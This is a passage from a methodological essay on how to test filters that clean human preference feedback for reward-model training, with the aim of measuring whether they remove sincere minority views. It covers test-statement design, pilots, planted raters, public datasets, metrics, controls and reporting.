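The hospice statement rests on a premise that anyone can check. In the United States, Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, covers hospice care for patients whom doctors expect to live six months or less, so a patient with four months left can qualify. The statement works as a popular error only if most raters believe the premise, so the developer has to ask about it separately. That question also identifies raters who know the rule but would still avoid the subject, perhaps because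 the word "hospice" frightens patients. These raters are expressing a value, which the facts about Medicare don't refute.

A popular error can also come from skimming. Like the landlord statement, "A doctor owes a dying patient complete honesty, and so should tell the patient's employer everything" opens with something agreeable and ends with something most people would reject. Here the developer can ask raters afterwards whom the doctor is supposed to tell.

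If a filter treats paired wordings differently, the cause may be the raters or the score. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate". In their own small survey, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only in minor wording. To separate the two causes, the developer can copy one set of votes onto both wordings and score each copy. A method that uses only votes, such as Dawid and Skene's, will give both copies the same score. A reward model may score them differently, and so may the method of Xu and colleagues, which takes the length and wording of responses into account.

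Percentages make it easy to show that two wordings mean the same thing. Ordinary paraphrase is riskier because it can change the meaning. "A doctor must never lie to a terminally ill patient" is close to the truth-telling statement but not equivalent, since a doctor who says nothing hasn't lied. A rater can accept one and reject the other without contradicting themselves.

### Vague agreement and items with nothing to judge

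Almost everyone will agree that a doctor should be honest with a terminally ill patient, but they may disagree about follow-up cases, such as whether the doctor should say anything to a patient who has asked not to know, or offer a prognosis before being asked. Two raters who endorsed the vague statement may give opposite answers in both cases. Under an agreement-based score, they receive equal credit for endorsing the statement, but whichever of them is in the minority on the cases scores lower.

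Some consistency checks could go wrong here too. Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring whether a rater takes coherent positions across items on the same value. Someone who believes in honesty but would respect a patient's wish not to know might score badly on this measure, even though those positions don't contradict each other.

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a statement can win support without being good. Agora is a teaching platform where users draft a policy and a language model predicts how much each of 90 interviewed people would support it. In a study with 44 students, some could hear the interviewees explain their views, while the rest saw only the distribution of support. Both groups' proposals reached about 70–75% predicted support, but those from students who could hear the explanations scored higher for quality (0.46 against 0.35),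 though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The quality score comes from a rubric:

quality = validity × (specificity/3 + justification/2 + perspective acknowledgment) / 3

Validity is 1 for a good-faith proposal and 0 for anything else. Specificity runs from 0 (no clear stance) to 3 (several connected details), justification runs from 0 to 2, and perspective acknowledgment is 1 if the text engages with an opposing view. The rubric was made for policy proposals, but it can be stretched to value statements. "A doctor should be honest with a terminally ill patient" gives only a general direction, so it scores 0.11. The truth-telling statement specifies what the doctor should disclose and mentions the family's objection. It gets 2 for specificity and 1 for perspective acknowledgment, which gives it an overall score of 0.56, though it would probably win much less support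 than the first statement.

The evidence about vagueness is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The groups differed clearly in acknowledging other views but hardly at all in specificity (1.68 and 1.57 out of 3). The claim that vague or emotional wording sometimes raised support comes from student interviews, in which one student described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning". The support was also a model's prediction. Ravi and colleagues point out that broad support may rest on incompatible reasons, which is important for test statements. A writer can use the rubric in reverse by deliberately keeping specificity low, then write cases that reveal those reasons.

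The truth-telling question doesn't really fit the last kind, because people could care about any version of it. An item of that kind can keep the same setting but ask about the choice between "Good morning" and "Hello". A filter can drop all the feedback on that item without losing anything, but it shouldn't lower a rater's score for being in the minority, since raters end up there by chance. Raters need a "no preference" option on these items, and they shouldn't lose credit for choosing it.

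### The pilot

People may not respond to a statement as its writer intended, so the statements need a pilot with raters from several groups. Raters who share one outlook may all agree on a statement that divides other people.

Demographic quotas are a weak guide to raters' outlooks. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in their harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed the traits to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27.3% in a separate analysis. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between prompts, so traits could explain little of it. Still, a developer would do better to ask raters a separate set of value questions and group those who answer alike. That set must exclude the test statements, because groups formed from the answers to a statement will automatically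 differ on it.

Raters should answer first, then give a reason in a sentence or two. The reasons may show that the two camps were picturing different patients, for instance an alert woman of 50 who keeps asking questions and a confused man of 90 who gets frightened. The writer should then add the missing detail and try again, because the disagreement may disappear. Repeating items won't reveal such differences in reading, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviews or a statistical check called differential item functioning analysis. The analysis looks for items that people from different groups answer differently even though their answers to related items match, which suggests that the groups may be reading the item differently.

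The developer then repeats the statements after an interval. A few weeks is a reasonable compromise: long enough for most people to forget their answers and too short for many to change their minds. On a yes-or-no statement, a rater with no view will match their first answer half the time by luck. If a share n of the raters have no view and everyone else is perfectly steady, then

share of matching answers = 1 − n/2

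A match rate of 90% could therefore mean that up to 20% of raters have no view, and a rate of 75% could mean that up to half have none. Asking a third time helps, because someone answering at random will give three identical answers only a quarter of the time. But the developer shouldn't demand perfect consistency, since even attentive participants in the kidney study changed some of their answers.

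A statement counts as contested only if the groups differ on it and individuals' answers are stable over time. The truth-telling statement would pass if, for example, 85% of group A and 35% of group B endorsed it, and about 90% of each group gave the same answer three weeks later. If only 55% of group B gave the same answer, the group's answers would be close to random, and the gap between the groups would be weak evidence that their values differ.

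Sometimes individuals answer a statement consistently, but every group splits in the same proportions. The disagreement is sincere, so it shouldn't be treated as noise. The developer has probably grouped people by the wrong characteristic. Until the developer finds groups that differ on the statement, it can't be used to test whether a filter penalises one of them, and it should be kept separate.

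### Why a second sample is necessary

If you write a few hundred statements and keep the ones that divide the pilot raters most, some of those will have done so by luck.

Suppose 80% of people accept and 20% reject each of 200 statements, and 20 raters judge each one. On average, four raters will reject a statement, but by chance about six of the 200 statements will be rejected by eight or more. It will look as if at least 40% of people reject those six. If 20 new raters judge them, the rejection rate should average 20% again.

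This would ruin a test of a filter. If the developer picks the six on the first set of votes and then runs the filter on a second set, dissent will have fallen by half before the filter has done anything, and the filter will appear to suppress minorities. A developer who instead takes the first set's 40% as the true share of dissenters will judge the filter against a target that was too high.

The solution is to choose statements with one sample, confirm them with another, and use only the second sample's figures. The new raters should come from the same mix of groups, or the result may change for reasons other than chance. The writer shouldn't reword a statement between samples, because the first sample didn't rate the new wording.

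### Planted feedback

The pilot shows what people think about each statement, but in a large body of feedback nobody knows which judgements were careless. Yeh and Li had this problem with their cleaning methods. One way around it is to add judgements of known origin to the real ones and check which of the added ones the filter removes.

Random answers are the easiest to produce, and nearly any filter should catch a rater who gives many of them. Real carelessness is less random. A tired person may always pick the left-hand or longer response, or judge a statement by its first few words. The developer can program these habits or induce them in real people by showing the statement for two seconds or hiding its second half. Someone who sees only "A doctor owes a dying patient complete honesty" will endorse it in good faith, and the developer will know what that rater missed.

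The hardest planted test cases are simulated raters who answer like everyone else on most statements but vote together on a few target statements. They represent an organised attempt to influence the training data. Their usual answers earn them good agreement scores, which give weight to their votes on the targets. Huang and colleagues mention that some raters may supply "noisy or adversarial labels", but their published tests use existing datasets and don't add such labels.

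A coordinated group can cast exactly the same votes on the target statements as a sincere minority, such as group B in the ten-rater example. If the planted raters copy group B's votes, no score that uses votes alone can distinguish the two groups, so a filter that removes one will also remove the other. The test can measure how many sincere dissenting votes a filter removes for each coordinated vote it catches, and whether extra information, such as reasons or repeated answers, lowers that number, but it can't show that a filter solves the problem.

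Planted raters also change the data they are meant to test. If ten raters split six to four and three planted raters join the four, the minority label becomes the majority label, and an agreement-based score starts penalising the original six. The developer should therefore run the filter on copies of the data with and without planted raters, vary their number, and delete them all before training.

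The person who designs the planted items should preferably not know how the filter works. Otherwise the items may resemble what the filter was built to detect, as the flipped labels did in the test by Xu and colleagues. Catching carelessness that the filter's designers didn't have in mind is stronger evidence that the filter works.

### What existing datasets offer

Writing everything from scratch is slow, and several public datasets already contain value-laden material. None of them was made for testing a quality filter.

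| Dataset | Items | Who judged them | Judgements per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PluriHarms | 150 requests to a chatbot | 100 crowdworkers in the United States | 100 |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Usually one |
| VAL-Bench | 114,745 pairs of opposed prompts | No human ratings of the issues | None |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs of responses | 227 experts and crowdworkers | Four |

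PluriHarms is the best of the four for finding rater groups, because every rater judged every item. To build it, Li and colleagues took 5,692 prompts from a safety benchmark and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 prompts, mostly borderline ones. Raters' average scores rose with the intended level of harm (a rank correlation of 0.59), and raters disagreed more over the middle and upper levels than over the mildest ones. The algorithm chose the prompts before anyone had rated them, so it didn't favour ones that happened to divide one sample of raters. Anyone who now selects the prompts that raters disagreed on most will need new raters to confirm the disagreement.

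PluriHarms's main drawback is that it contains requests rather than value statements. A rater who scores a request at 80 may think the topic is dangerous or may suspect the person asking. No rater scores exactly the same request twice, so the data can't show whether an individual's view is stable. All the raters are in the United States and rate the requests in English.

PRISM covers far more outlooks. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Participants described their values in their own words, graded the responses, and wrote comments averaging 29 words. Abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict all came up often.

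But because participants chose their own topics, few of them judged the same thing. One cluster of people who had asked "Does God exist?" contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants, a balanced comparison but far too small to test a filter. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom "complicates controlled experiments". Participants also marked responses down for refusing to engage, so a low grade for an answer about abortion may be a complaint about evasiveness rather than a disagreement over values. PRISM is more useful as a source of topics and natural human phrasing than as a finished test.

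Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) collected opposed framings on a much larger scale for *VAL-Bench*. They searched English Wikipedia for sections with headings such as "Criticism" and "Scandals", and used the language model Gemma 3 to turn each suitable section into two prompts. The chatbot being tested is asked to explain why it believes one side in the first prompt, and why it believes the opposite side in the second. The benchmark measures whether the chatbot holds the same position both times. Human annotators checked 200 examples of the automatic scoring, but nobody asked people for their own views on the issues.

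These pairs can't serve as paired wordings, since the two halves are meant to disagree. They look more promising as an attention check, because a rater who endorses both halves may not be reading. But a thoughtful economist might accept both halves of one pair, in which the first prompt calls sweatshops a net negative for workers' well-being and the second calls them a necessary and even beneficial part of development in poor countries. Some of the issues are also very obscure, such as a boycott of one high school's cafeteria. Most raters would have no view on that, so their answers would look like disagreement until somebody repeated the question.

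MultiPref is the closest to the data that filters normally process. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, describes how it was collected. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair of responses. They rated how strong their preference was and judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. Those separate judgements could show that two raters agree about which response is safer and differ only in how much safety matters to them.

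One way to look for popular errors is to find pairs of responses where both experts disagree with both crowdworkers. Four people choosing at random would produce that pattern one time in eight, so each candidate needs checking against the facts. Four judgements are also too few to show whether groups differ on an item, and each rater judged only about 184 of the 10,461 pairs on average. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements concern style, and that the value-laden ones are often about refusals. In 20% of their MultiPref sample, raters disagreed partly over which of two refusals was better, as with a prompt asking why Latinos are privileged. A developer could turn such disputes into explicit value statements, but would then have to collect new votes.

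### Politics, translation and model-written statements

The writers' own views can bias the wording of the statements. The phrase "the full truth" makes telling the patient sound admirable, so a rater who rejects the statement appears to oppose truth. It would be fairer to show half the raters a reversed version, such as "If the family asks, a doctor should keep the full diagnosis from a terminally ill patient." This also guards against people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. Writers should come from both camps where possible, and members of each camp should accept the wording as a fair account of the view they reject.

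Writers can also slant the set as a whole. If every popular error is one that conservatives tend to make, a filter that favours liberal raters will appear good at detecting falsehoods, so the set also needs errors that liberals tend to make. The choice of twins can be slanted too, because statements that seem uncontested to the writers may only be uncontested among their colleagues. In PluriHarms, liberal, male and more educated raters tended to give lower harm scores. The effects were small, but a team made up only of such people might still misjudge which statements nobody would object to.

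Translation can change what a statement tests. The hospice premise is false under Medicare's rules, but a literal translation could turn this popular error into a sound argument in a country with different rules. German can render "should" as "soll" or "sollte", and "soll" sounds more like an order, so the choice may change the answers of people who think doctors ought to tell patients the truth but shouldn't be forced to. Having a second translator turn the statement back into English will catch some of these changes. The pilot still has to be repeated in each language, because two wordings that match in English may not match in German, and two camps may become one.

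Language models can draft hundreds of statements in minutes, but a model similar to the scorer will tend to use phrasing that is familiar to the scorer and choose issues that the scorer can already identify as controversial. The test will then miss disputes that are absent from both models' knowledge. Gemma 3 chose the issues and wrote the prompts in VAL-Bench, so developers should be cautious about using those prompts to test a Gemma model as a judge. Statements written by people, or by several unrelated models, are safer. Recording the source of each statement makes it easy to check whether the scorer does better on statements from models related to it.

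Finally, developers should settle the statements before running the filter on them. A developer who tries 500 statements and keeps the 50 on which the filter did worst has partly selected for bad luck, which is the same problem as keeping the most divided items from the pilot. Those 50 are worth investigating, but measuring how often the filter fails on them requires fresh feedback.

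## Measuring a filter on the test statements

Developers often judge quality control by how well labels match the majority label. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had eight workers label each post as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, and measured quality as the share of labels that matched the majority. When the first two production batches scored 0.746 and 0.710, against 0.798 in the best trial, the researchers looked for malicious workers. That was fairly reasonable, because the workers were identifying someone else's view rather than giving their own. On value statements, the share of matching labels also rises when a filter removes people who disagree with the majority.

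Suppose a developer has 1,000 judgements on contested statements. Of these, 630 are sincere and agree with the majority, 270 are sincere and disagree with it, and 100 are random clicks, half of which match the majority. The filter removes 20 of the sincere majority judgements, 100 of the sincere dissenting ones and 80 of the random clicks. The table compares this filter with four alternatives.

| | Agreement with the majority | Random clicks removed | Share of removals that were random clicks | Sincere dissent removed | Sincere majority removed | Minority share of sincere feedback |
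|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 68% | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| The filter | 77.5% | 80% | 40% | 37% | 3.2% | 21.8% |
| Removing 200 at random | 68% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Removing only the random clicks | 70% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Removing every vote against the majority | 100% | 50% | 16% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The filter raises agreement, the usual measure of success, by 9.5 points. But it removes sincere dissent at nearly 12 times the rate of sincere majority judgements, and most of what it removes isn't careless. A rule that deletes everyone who disagrees would score highest on agreement, while a perfect filter would reach only 70%. A developer who chose by agreement would therefore pick this filter over the perfect one.

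### Seven measures

The measures below need test statements whose kind the developer knows in advance, and some planted careless feedback.

| Measure | Calculation | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Planted careless judgements removed ÷ all planted careless judgements | All statements |
| Precision | Careless judgements removed ÷ all judgements removed | All statements |
| Dissent gap | Removal rate for sincere minority judgements − removal rate for sincere majority judgements | Sincere value conflicts |
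| Minority share | Sincere minority judgements ÷ all sincere judgements, before and after | Sincere value conflicts |
| Wording change | Score under one wording − score under the other, for the same votes | Paired wordings |
| Survival of the correct minority | Correct minority judgements kept ÷ all correct minority judgements | Popular errors |
| Verdicts flipped | Statements whose majority answer changes ÷ all statements | All statements |

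If a filter down-weights feedback, the developer can use weights in place of counts, so a judgement with a weight of 0.4 counts as 60% removed. A filter that relabels feedback needs more care. If the filter in the example had flipped the 200 judgements instead of removing them, 190 of the 900 sincere judgements (21%) would carry the minority's label, including 20 from people who hold the majority view.

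Precision depends on how much of the feedback is careless, which the developer partly controls in a test. If only 2% of the judgements in the example were random, and the filter removed each type at the same rate as before, its precision would fall from 40% to about 11%. A test with many planted judgements can therefore make a filter look far more precise than it will be on ordinary data. Some of the real raters will also have been careless without anyone knowing, so if the developer counts only planted judgements as careless, the measured precision will be too low.

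On popular errors, a good filter would keep the correct minority at a higher rate than the mistaken majority. A score that uses only votes can't do this while also treating both sides of a sincere conflict equally, because a seven-to-three vote looks the same in both cases. At best, such a score would remove the correct minority no faster than everyone else.

The share of verdicts flipped is easy to misread. A filter that removes dissent makes existing majorities larger, so it may flip hardly any verdicts while doing a lot of damage. Close votes can also flip by chance. If 11 raters split six to five and the developer removes two votes at random, the verdict flips 27% of the time.

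*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adapt to different style preferences, includes a strict consistency test that developers can adapt for paired wordings. For each preference, the benchmark has three prompts that phrase the same request differently, and a reward model counts as consistent only if it ranks four responses in the same order under all three. For a filter, the developer can report how often the decision to keep or remove a judgement changes with the wording.

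The developer should report the average change with its sign as well as the average size of the change, because random variation mostly cancels out in the signed average and a systematic bias doesn't. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found such a bias when it gave a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family the same response under two prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The rewards were systematically higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found a similar problem in reward models for images, and concluded that anyone who curates data with them applies "a demographically skewed filter".

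### Filters tested on known spammers

The closest published test of this kind uses raters whom earlier researchers had identified as spammers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) applied three reliability scores to two datasets. In DICES-350, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 items, and 19 of them were known spammers. In a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 207 people answered the same 16 questions about their work, and 40 were known spammers.

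One score was the rater's average agreement with every other rater, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa). Another, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but penalises a rater less for disagreeing on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is related to Dawid and Skene's model and estimates how often each rater gives the true answer instead of spamming. Fleisig and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring raters a few at a time and compared the results with those from removing raters at random.

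Accuracy here is the share of raters correctly classed as spammers or non-spammers. Removing nobody gives a baseline of 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the survey. On the survey, no method beat this baseline at any cut-off. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat it only while removing fewer than 10% of the raters, even though 15% were spammers.

Removing raters raises this kind of accuracy only if more than half of those removed are spammers. The survey results therefore mean that at least half the people removed at every cut-off were genuine. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that developers should remove fewer than 5% of raters by these methods.

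They also planted spammers who clicked at random and spammers who always gave the most common answer in the dataset. All three scores caught the random clickers fairly well. Kappa and CrowdTruth missed the spammers who always gave the most common answer, because that answer gets decent agreement on divisive items. MACE caught them perfectly on DICES-350, but on the survey it did worse than removing nobody.

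Most of the real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave unusually uniform answers. A test that plants only random clicks would therefore overstate how well a filter catches real spam. The developer should report recall separately for each kind of carelessness.

This is good evidence that agreement-based filters remove many genuine raters, but the evidence that they specifically remove dissenters is less direct. Fleisig and colleagues found that filtering usually reduced the variety of answers while random removal did not, and that the average rating eventually moved away from the genuine raters' average. But removing random clickers also reduces variety, and Fleisig and colleagues don't report separate removal rates for genuine raters in the majority and minority. The spammer labels are also imperfect because the people who assigned them relied partly on the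 raters' answers.

Separating mistakes from dissent requires a standard other than the vote. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used annotators' later judgments of their own reasons. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the reasons, including their own, with names removed. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it. By this standard, 129 of 878 labels (14.7%) were errors.

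Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested ways of finding those errors. One method ranked the labels by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them for the same sentences. Of the 100 labels ranked most suspect, 35 were errors. Nearly all the rest, between 54 and 65, were valid labels on items with more than one defensible answer. The ranking found more errors than random picking would, but a filter built on it would remove more valid labels than errors.

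The review could also work on value statements, where it would give the developer a set of sincere minority judgements that doesn't depend on the majority. But a rater who reads three opposing reasons may abandon a sincere view out of doubt or a wish to fit in, and the study would record that as an error. Asking raters to review their own reasons before they see anyone else's would reduce this risk.

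### Controls and sample size

A filter changes both how much data remains and which data remains. Separating these effects requires comparing the filter with random removal at the same rate, as well as with no filter. In the example, random removal leaves the minority's share at 30%, so the fall to 21.8% comes from which data the filter removes.

Published evaluations often don't compare a filter with random removal. In the main tests of PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li compared each cleaning method only with no cleaning. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had a "win-tie rate" above 50% against the model trained on uncleaned data, yet ten of them lowered the average grade from the reward model. Ties count in the cleaned model's favour, so even a useless filter could pass 50%. Only random removal would show what a useless filter scores. RGPO dropped 1,753 more comparisons from MultiPref as ties than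 the ordinary vote did, but the main tests by Huang and colleagues don't include a run that drops the same number at random.

Another control breaks up the rater groups by shuffling which rater cast which vote on each contested statement, while keeping the vote counts the same. The developer then runs the filter again. In the ten-rater example, group B's members scored 0.59 because they dissented together on the same 40 statements. After shuffling, the dissent would be spread about equally across all ten raters, and each would score about 0.84. If the dissent gap mostly disappears, the filter was penalising people who repeatedly dissent together. If it remains, the filter penalises minority answers no matter who gives them.

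Shuffling can also show whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, checked whether its filter favoured pairs on which annotators felt confident. The researchers used 100,000 random shuffles to compare the kept and removed pairs and found no such tendency. Average confidence was 1.49 out of 2 before filtering and 1.51 after. To test a dissent gap, the developer would randomly reassign the labels "group A" and "group B" among the raters and count how often the gap was as large as the real one. Ten raters are too few for a strong result, since there are only 120 ways to choose which three belong to group B.

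Smaller gaps need a lot of data. To distinguish a 15% removal rate from a 10% one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 680 independent judgements per group. The calculation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.15 − 0.10)²

Judgements from the same rater aren't independent. If each rater gives m judgements and ρ is the correlation between the filter's decisions on two judgements by the same rater, the required number grows by a factor of

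1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,970 judgements from 99 people. Asking each person more questions helps only up to a point, because at that correlation each group needs at least 68 raters however many judgements each one makes. If the filter removes whole raters, ρ is 1 and the developer needs 680 people per group however many questions they answer.

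Even the large gap in the 1,000-judgement example could depend on a few raters. If nine people made the 270 dissenting judgements and the filter removed whole raters, losing about a third of the dissent would mean losing three people.

Results also cluster by statement, since a filter may do badly on one topic and well on the rest. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot responses. Their statistical model included a separate adjustment for each participant and item, so that one harsh rater or one shocking response would not be mistaken for a difference between groups. The same approach would suit an analysis of removal rates.

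### When models grade a model-based filter

Suppose a reward model used as a filter leans towards the view that children must take in their parents. It removes many votes against that view, and a chatbot trained on the remaining votes learns to affirm the duty. If a second reward model with the same leaning then grades the chatbot, the grade goes up whatever the raters' reasons were for their votes, but the developer concludes that the filter removed bad feedback.

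PrefCleanBench is partly circular in this way, because GPT-4o judged the results with the same prompt it had used as a filter. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped the GPT-4o filter much, since its win-tie rate was below 50% on two of the four datasets. Yeh and Li also report high agreement between the judge and human annotators, but that check covered 50 items from one dataset.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that a reward model often disagreed with the recorded labels in public preference datasets, and took this as support for filtering by reward. But the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does the opposite. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, it keeps the minority's judgements that a general reward model disagrees with, because they carry the group's distinctive preferences, and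 drops those the general model already predicts.

Using a different model as grader helps, but the two models need to be unrelated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes "preference leakage", where the model that produces training data and the model that evaluates the result are closely related. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured a related bias in 13,760 judgements of medical answers. Language models ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, with or without a grading rubric. The paper recommends panels of judges from several model families. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out that this kind of overlap may be accidental, for example when two teams use the same underlying model.

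Unrelated models can still favor the same view about what children owe their parents, and a model's overall accuracy won't show this. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that language-model judges have quite different preferences, and warns that a single figure for agreement with humans can hide these differences. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, the reward model that supplied the main grades in PrefCleanBench, later picked the response that fitted the stated preference in 67.33% of RMGAP's comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested reached only 69.97%. Those preferences concern style, such as formal or casual wording, and the prompts state them explicitly. The same models probably won't do better on moral disagreements that are left unstated.

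New human judgements can avoid the circularity of checking one model against another. Liu and colleagues compared their filter's decisions with human preferences and report high agreement. When they repeated the check with two older reward models as the filter, people agreed with 69% and 72% of the decisions to keep a label but only 57% and 61% of the decisions to flip one. On contested statements, the check needs people from both camps and separate results for each, because otherwise it measures agreement with the majority of the new judges.

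Helpfulness benchmarks have the same problems, and they also test the wrong thing. Huang and colleagues used two, AlpacaEval 2 for general conversation and Arena-Hard for difficult requests. A filter could remove every dissenting judgement about end-of-life care without changing how well a chatbot debugs code. The gains Huang and colleagues report are evidence about helpfulness, but they don't show whose values the filter removed.

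### Training reward models on what remains

Removal rates show what a filter does to the data. To see whether that matters, the developer can train reward models from the same starting point on three versions of the feedback: all of it, the part the filter keeps, and a random part of the same size. Each version needs several training runs because results vary from run to run. The held-out judgements for the test must come from attentive raters in every group and must not be filtered, because filtering would remove the people whose views the reward model might have lost.

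In the 1,000-judgement example, a reward model that exactly reproduced its training data would give the majority's answer a probability of 68% without the filter and 77.5% with it. The true figure among sincere raters is 70%. The filter therefore increased the error from 2 points to 7.5, even though it removed 80% of the random clicks.

Ordinary accuracy would miss this. Both models favour the majority's answer, so both correctly predict 70% of the sincere judgements. The average error per judgement, meaning one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, is actively misleading:

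| | Majority raters | Minority raters | All sincere raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all feedback | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.428 |
| Trained on filtered feedback | 0.225 | 0.775 | 0.390 |

The overall error falls because the majority is larger, even though the error for the minority rises. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) measures this kind of error for individual raters and compares it across demographic groups, a comparison worth copying. The developer should also report the log loss, which reward-model training reduces, because it is lowest when the predicted split matches the real one. Here the filter raises it slightly, from 0.612 to 0.626.

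The desired prediction depends on the kind of statement. For a sincere conflict, it should match the split among attentive raters, and for an uncontested twin, it should stay close to certainty. When there is nothing to judge, it should be near 50%. For a popular error, it should move towards the careful readers' answer, or at least not away from it. Averaging the results across all these kinds would let success on easy statements hide failure on contested ones.

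Ali and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they trained chatbots directly and compared ways of handling disagreement between raters instead of using a learned filter. Participants rated responses to gender-related prompts. Training on every rating lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242. Averaging the ratings for each response lowered it by 0.229, majority vote by 0.158, and a single rater's judgement by 0.146. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed, which amounts to an item-level filter, lowered it by 0.039.

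Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so keeping only unanimous items made the training set much smaller, which may partly explain the worse result. The comparison has no random sample of the same size, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of dropping disputed items. The amount of data probably isn't the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one label per response and did nearly as well as keeping every label.

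Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored both sets of models, so the difference shows that the source of the feedback changes the model, but not that liberals' feedback is better. In the original ratings, conservatives had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than liberals had, which suggests that the two groups applied different standards. A fairer test would have each group judge both sets of models.

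### What a report on a filter should disclose

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 describe their annotation, records with a yes or no whether each paper mentions quality filtering. A "yes" doesn't show whose answers were removed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) calls cleaning after annotation "a secondary site of erasure" and cites findings that automatic filters for image data excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates than they appeared in the raw data. Outsiders can rarely check whom a filter excluded, because the removed feedback tends not to be available. Of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered, only two still had both several answers per question and the answers of known spammers.

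A developer who reports on a filter should therefore disclose:

- what the score compares each judgement with, and whether the raters' job was to apply the developer's policy, provide evidence or decide the matter
- whether the filter acts on raters, judgements or items, and whether it removes, down-weights or relabels them
- the cut-off, and whether the developer chose it before seeing the results (for some PrefCleanBench methods, Yeh and Li tried four removal rates and reported the best)
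- how much feedback there was before and after filtering, for each rater group and each kind of statement
- removal rates for sincere majority and sincere minority judgements, how the developer established that they were sincere, and margins of error that allow for clustering by rater and statement
- recall for each type of planted carelessness, how much of it the developer planted, and the precision to expect at a realistic rate
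- changes between paired wordings, survival of the correct minority on popular errors, and verdicts flipped
- the same figures for random removal at the same rate and for shuffled rater groups
- every model that helped to write the statements, filter the feedback or grade the results, and which of them are related
- reward-model results for each rater group, on judgements that the filter never touched
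- the removed judgements themselves, with anonymous rater identifiers, unless privacy prevents it

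## What to do with feedback on which raters divide

If a test shows that a filter removes sincere dissent, the developer still needs protection against careless raters. One option is to look for carelessness without comparing raters' opinions. Ali and colleagues removed raters who failed attention checks, finished in under five minutes, or showed a suspicious pattern, such as giving a response the same rating on all five scales. These raters made up about 25% of the people they recruited. Dissenters can pass all of these checks. The last check needs care, because an honest rater may be neutral about a bland response on all five scales.

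These checks leave the developer with divided feedback from people who were mostly paying attention. What to do with it depends on why the raters disagree.

### Clearer questions

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish noise, unwanted variation that hides the true label, from signal, disagreement that arises because people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Disagreement about how often the name "Susan" appears in a document is noise because the count has one right answer, while most disagreement among careful raters about whether a remark is sexist is signal because that question has no single right answer. Some noise remains even in judgments of the second kind, and they recommend reducing it with short tasks, practice rounds and a small pilot in which researchers ask whether a clearer instruction would settle each disagreement.

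Clearer instructions help with disagreements about what the question means, including the differences in criteria and thresholds that Yeh and colleagues found. A rule about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI would probably have brought two of the three psychiatrists much closer to agreement. But adding detail to the statement about ageing parents wouldn't reconcile two people who both picture a kind parent and still disagree about the duty.

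Instructions can also produce too much agreement. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who wanted raters to agree on how violent television programmes were. The raters did agree, but their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* alongside the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The same could happen with values. If the guideline says to prefer responses that put family duties first, raters will agree about ageing parents because the developer has told them the answer. This agreement is acceptable only if the raters' job is to apply the developer's policy.

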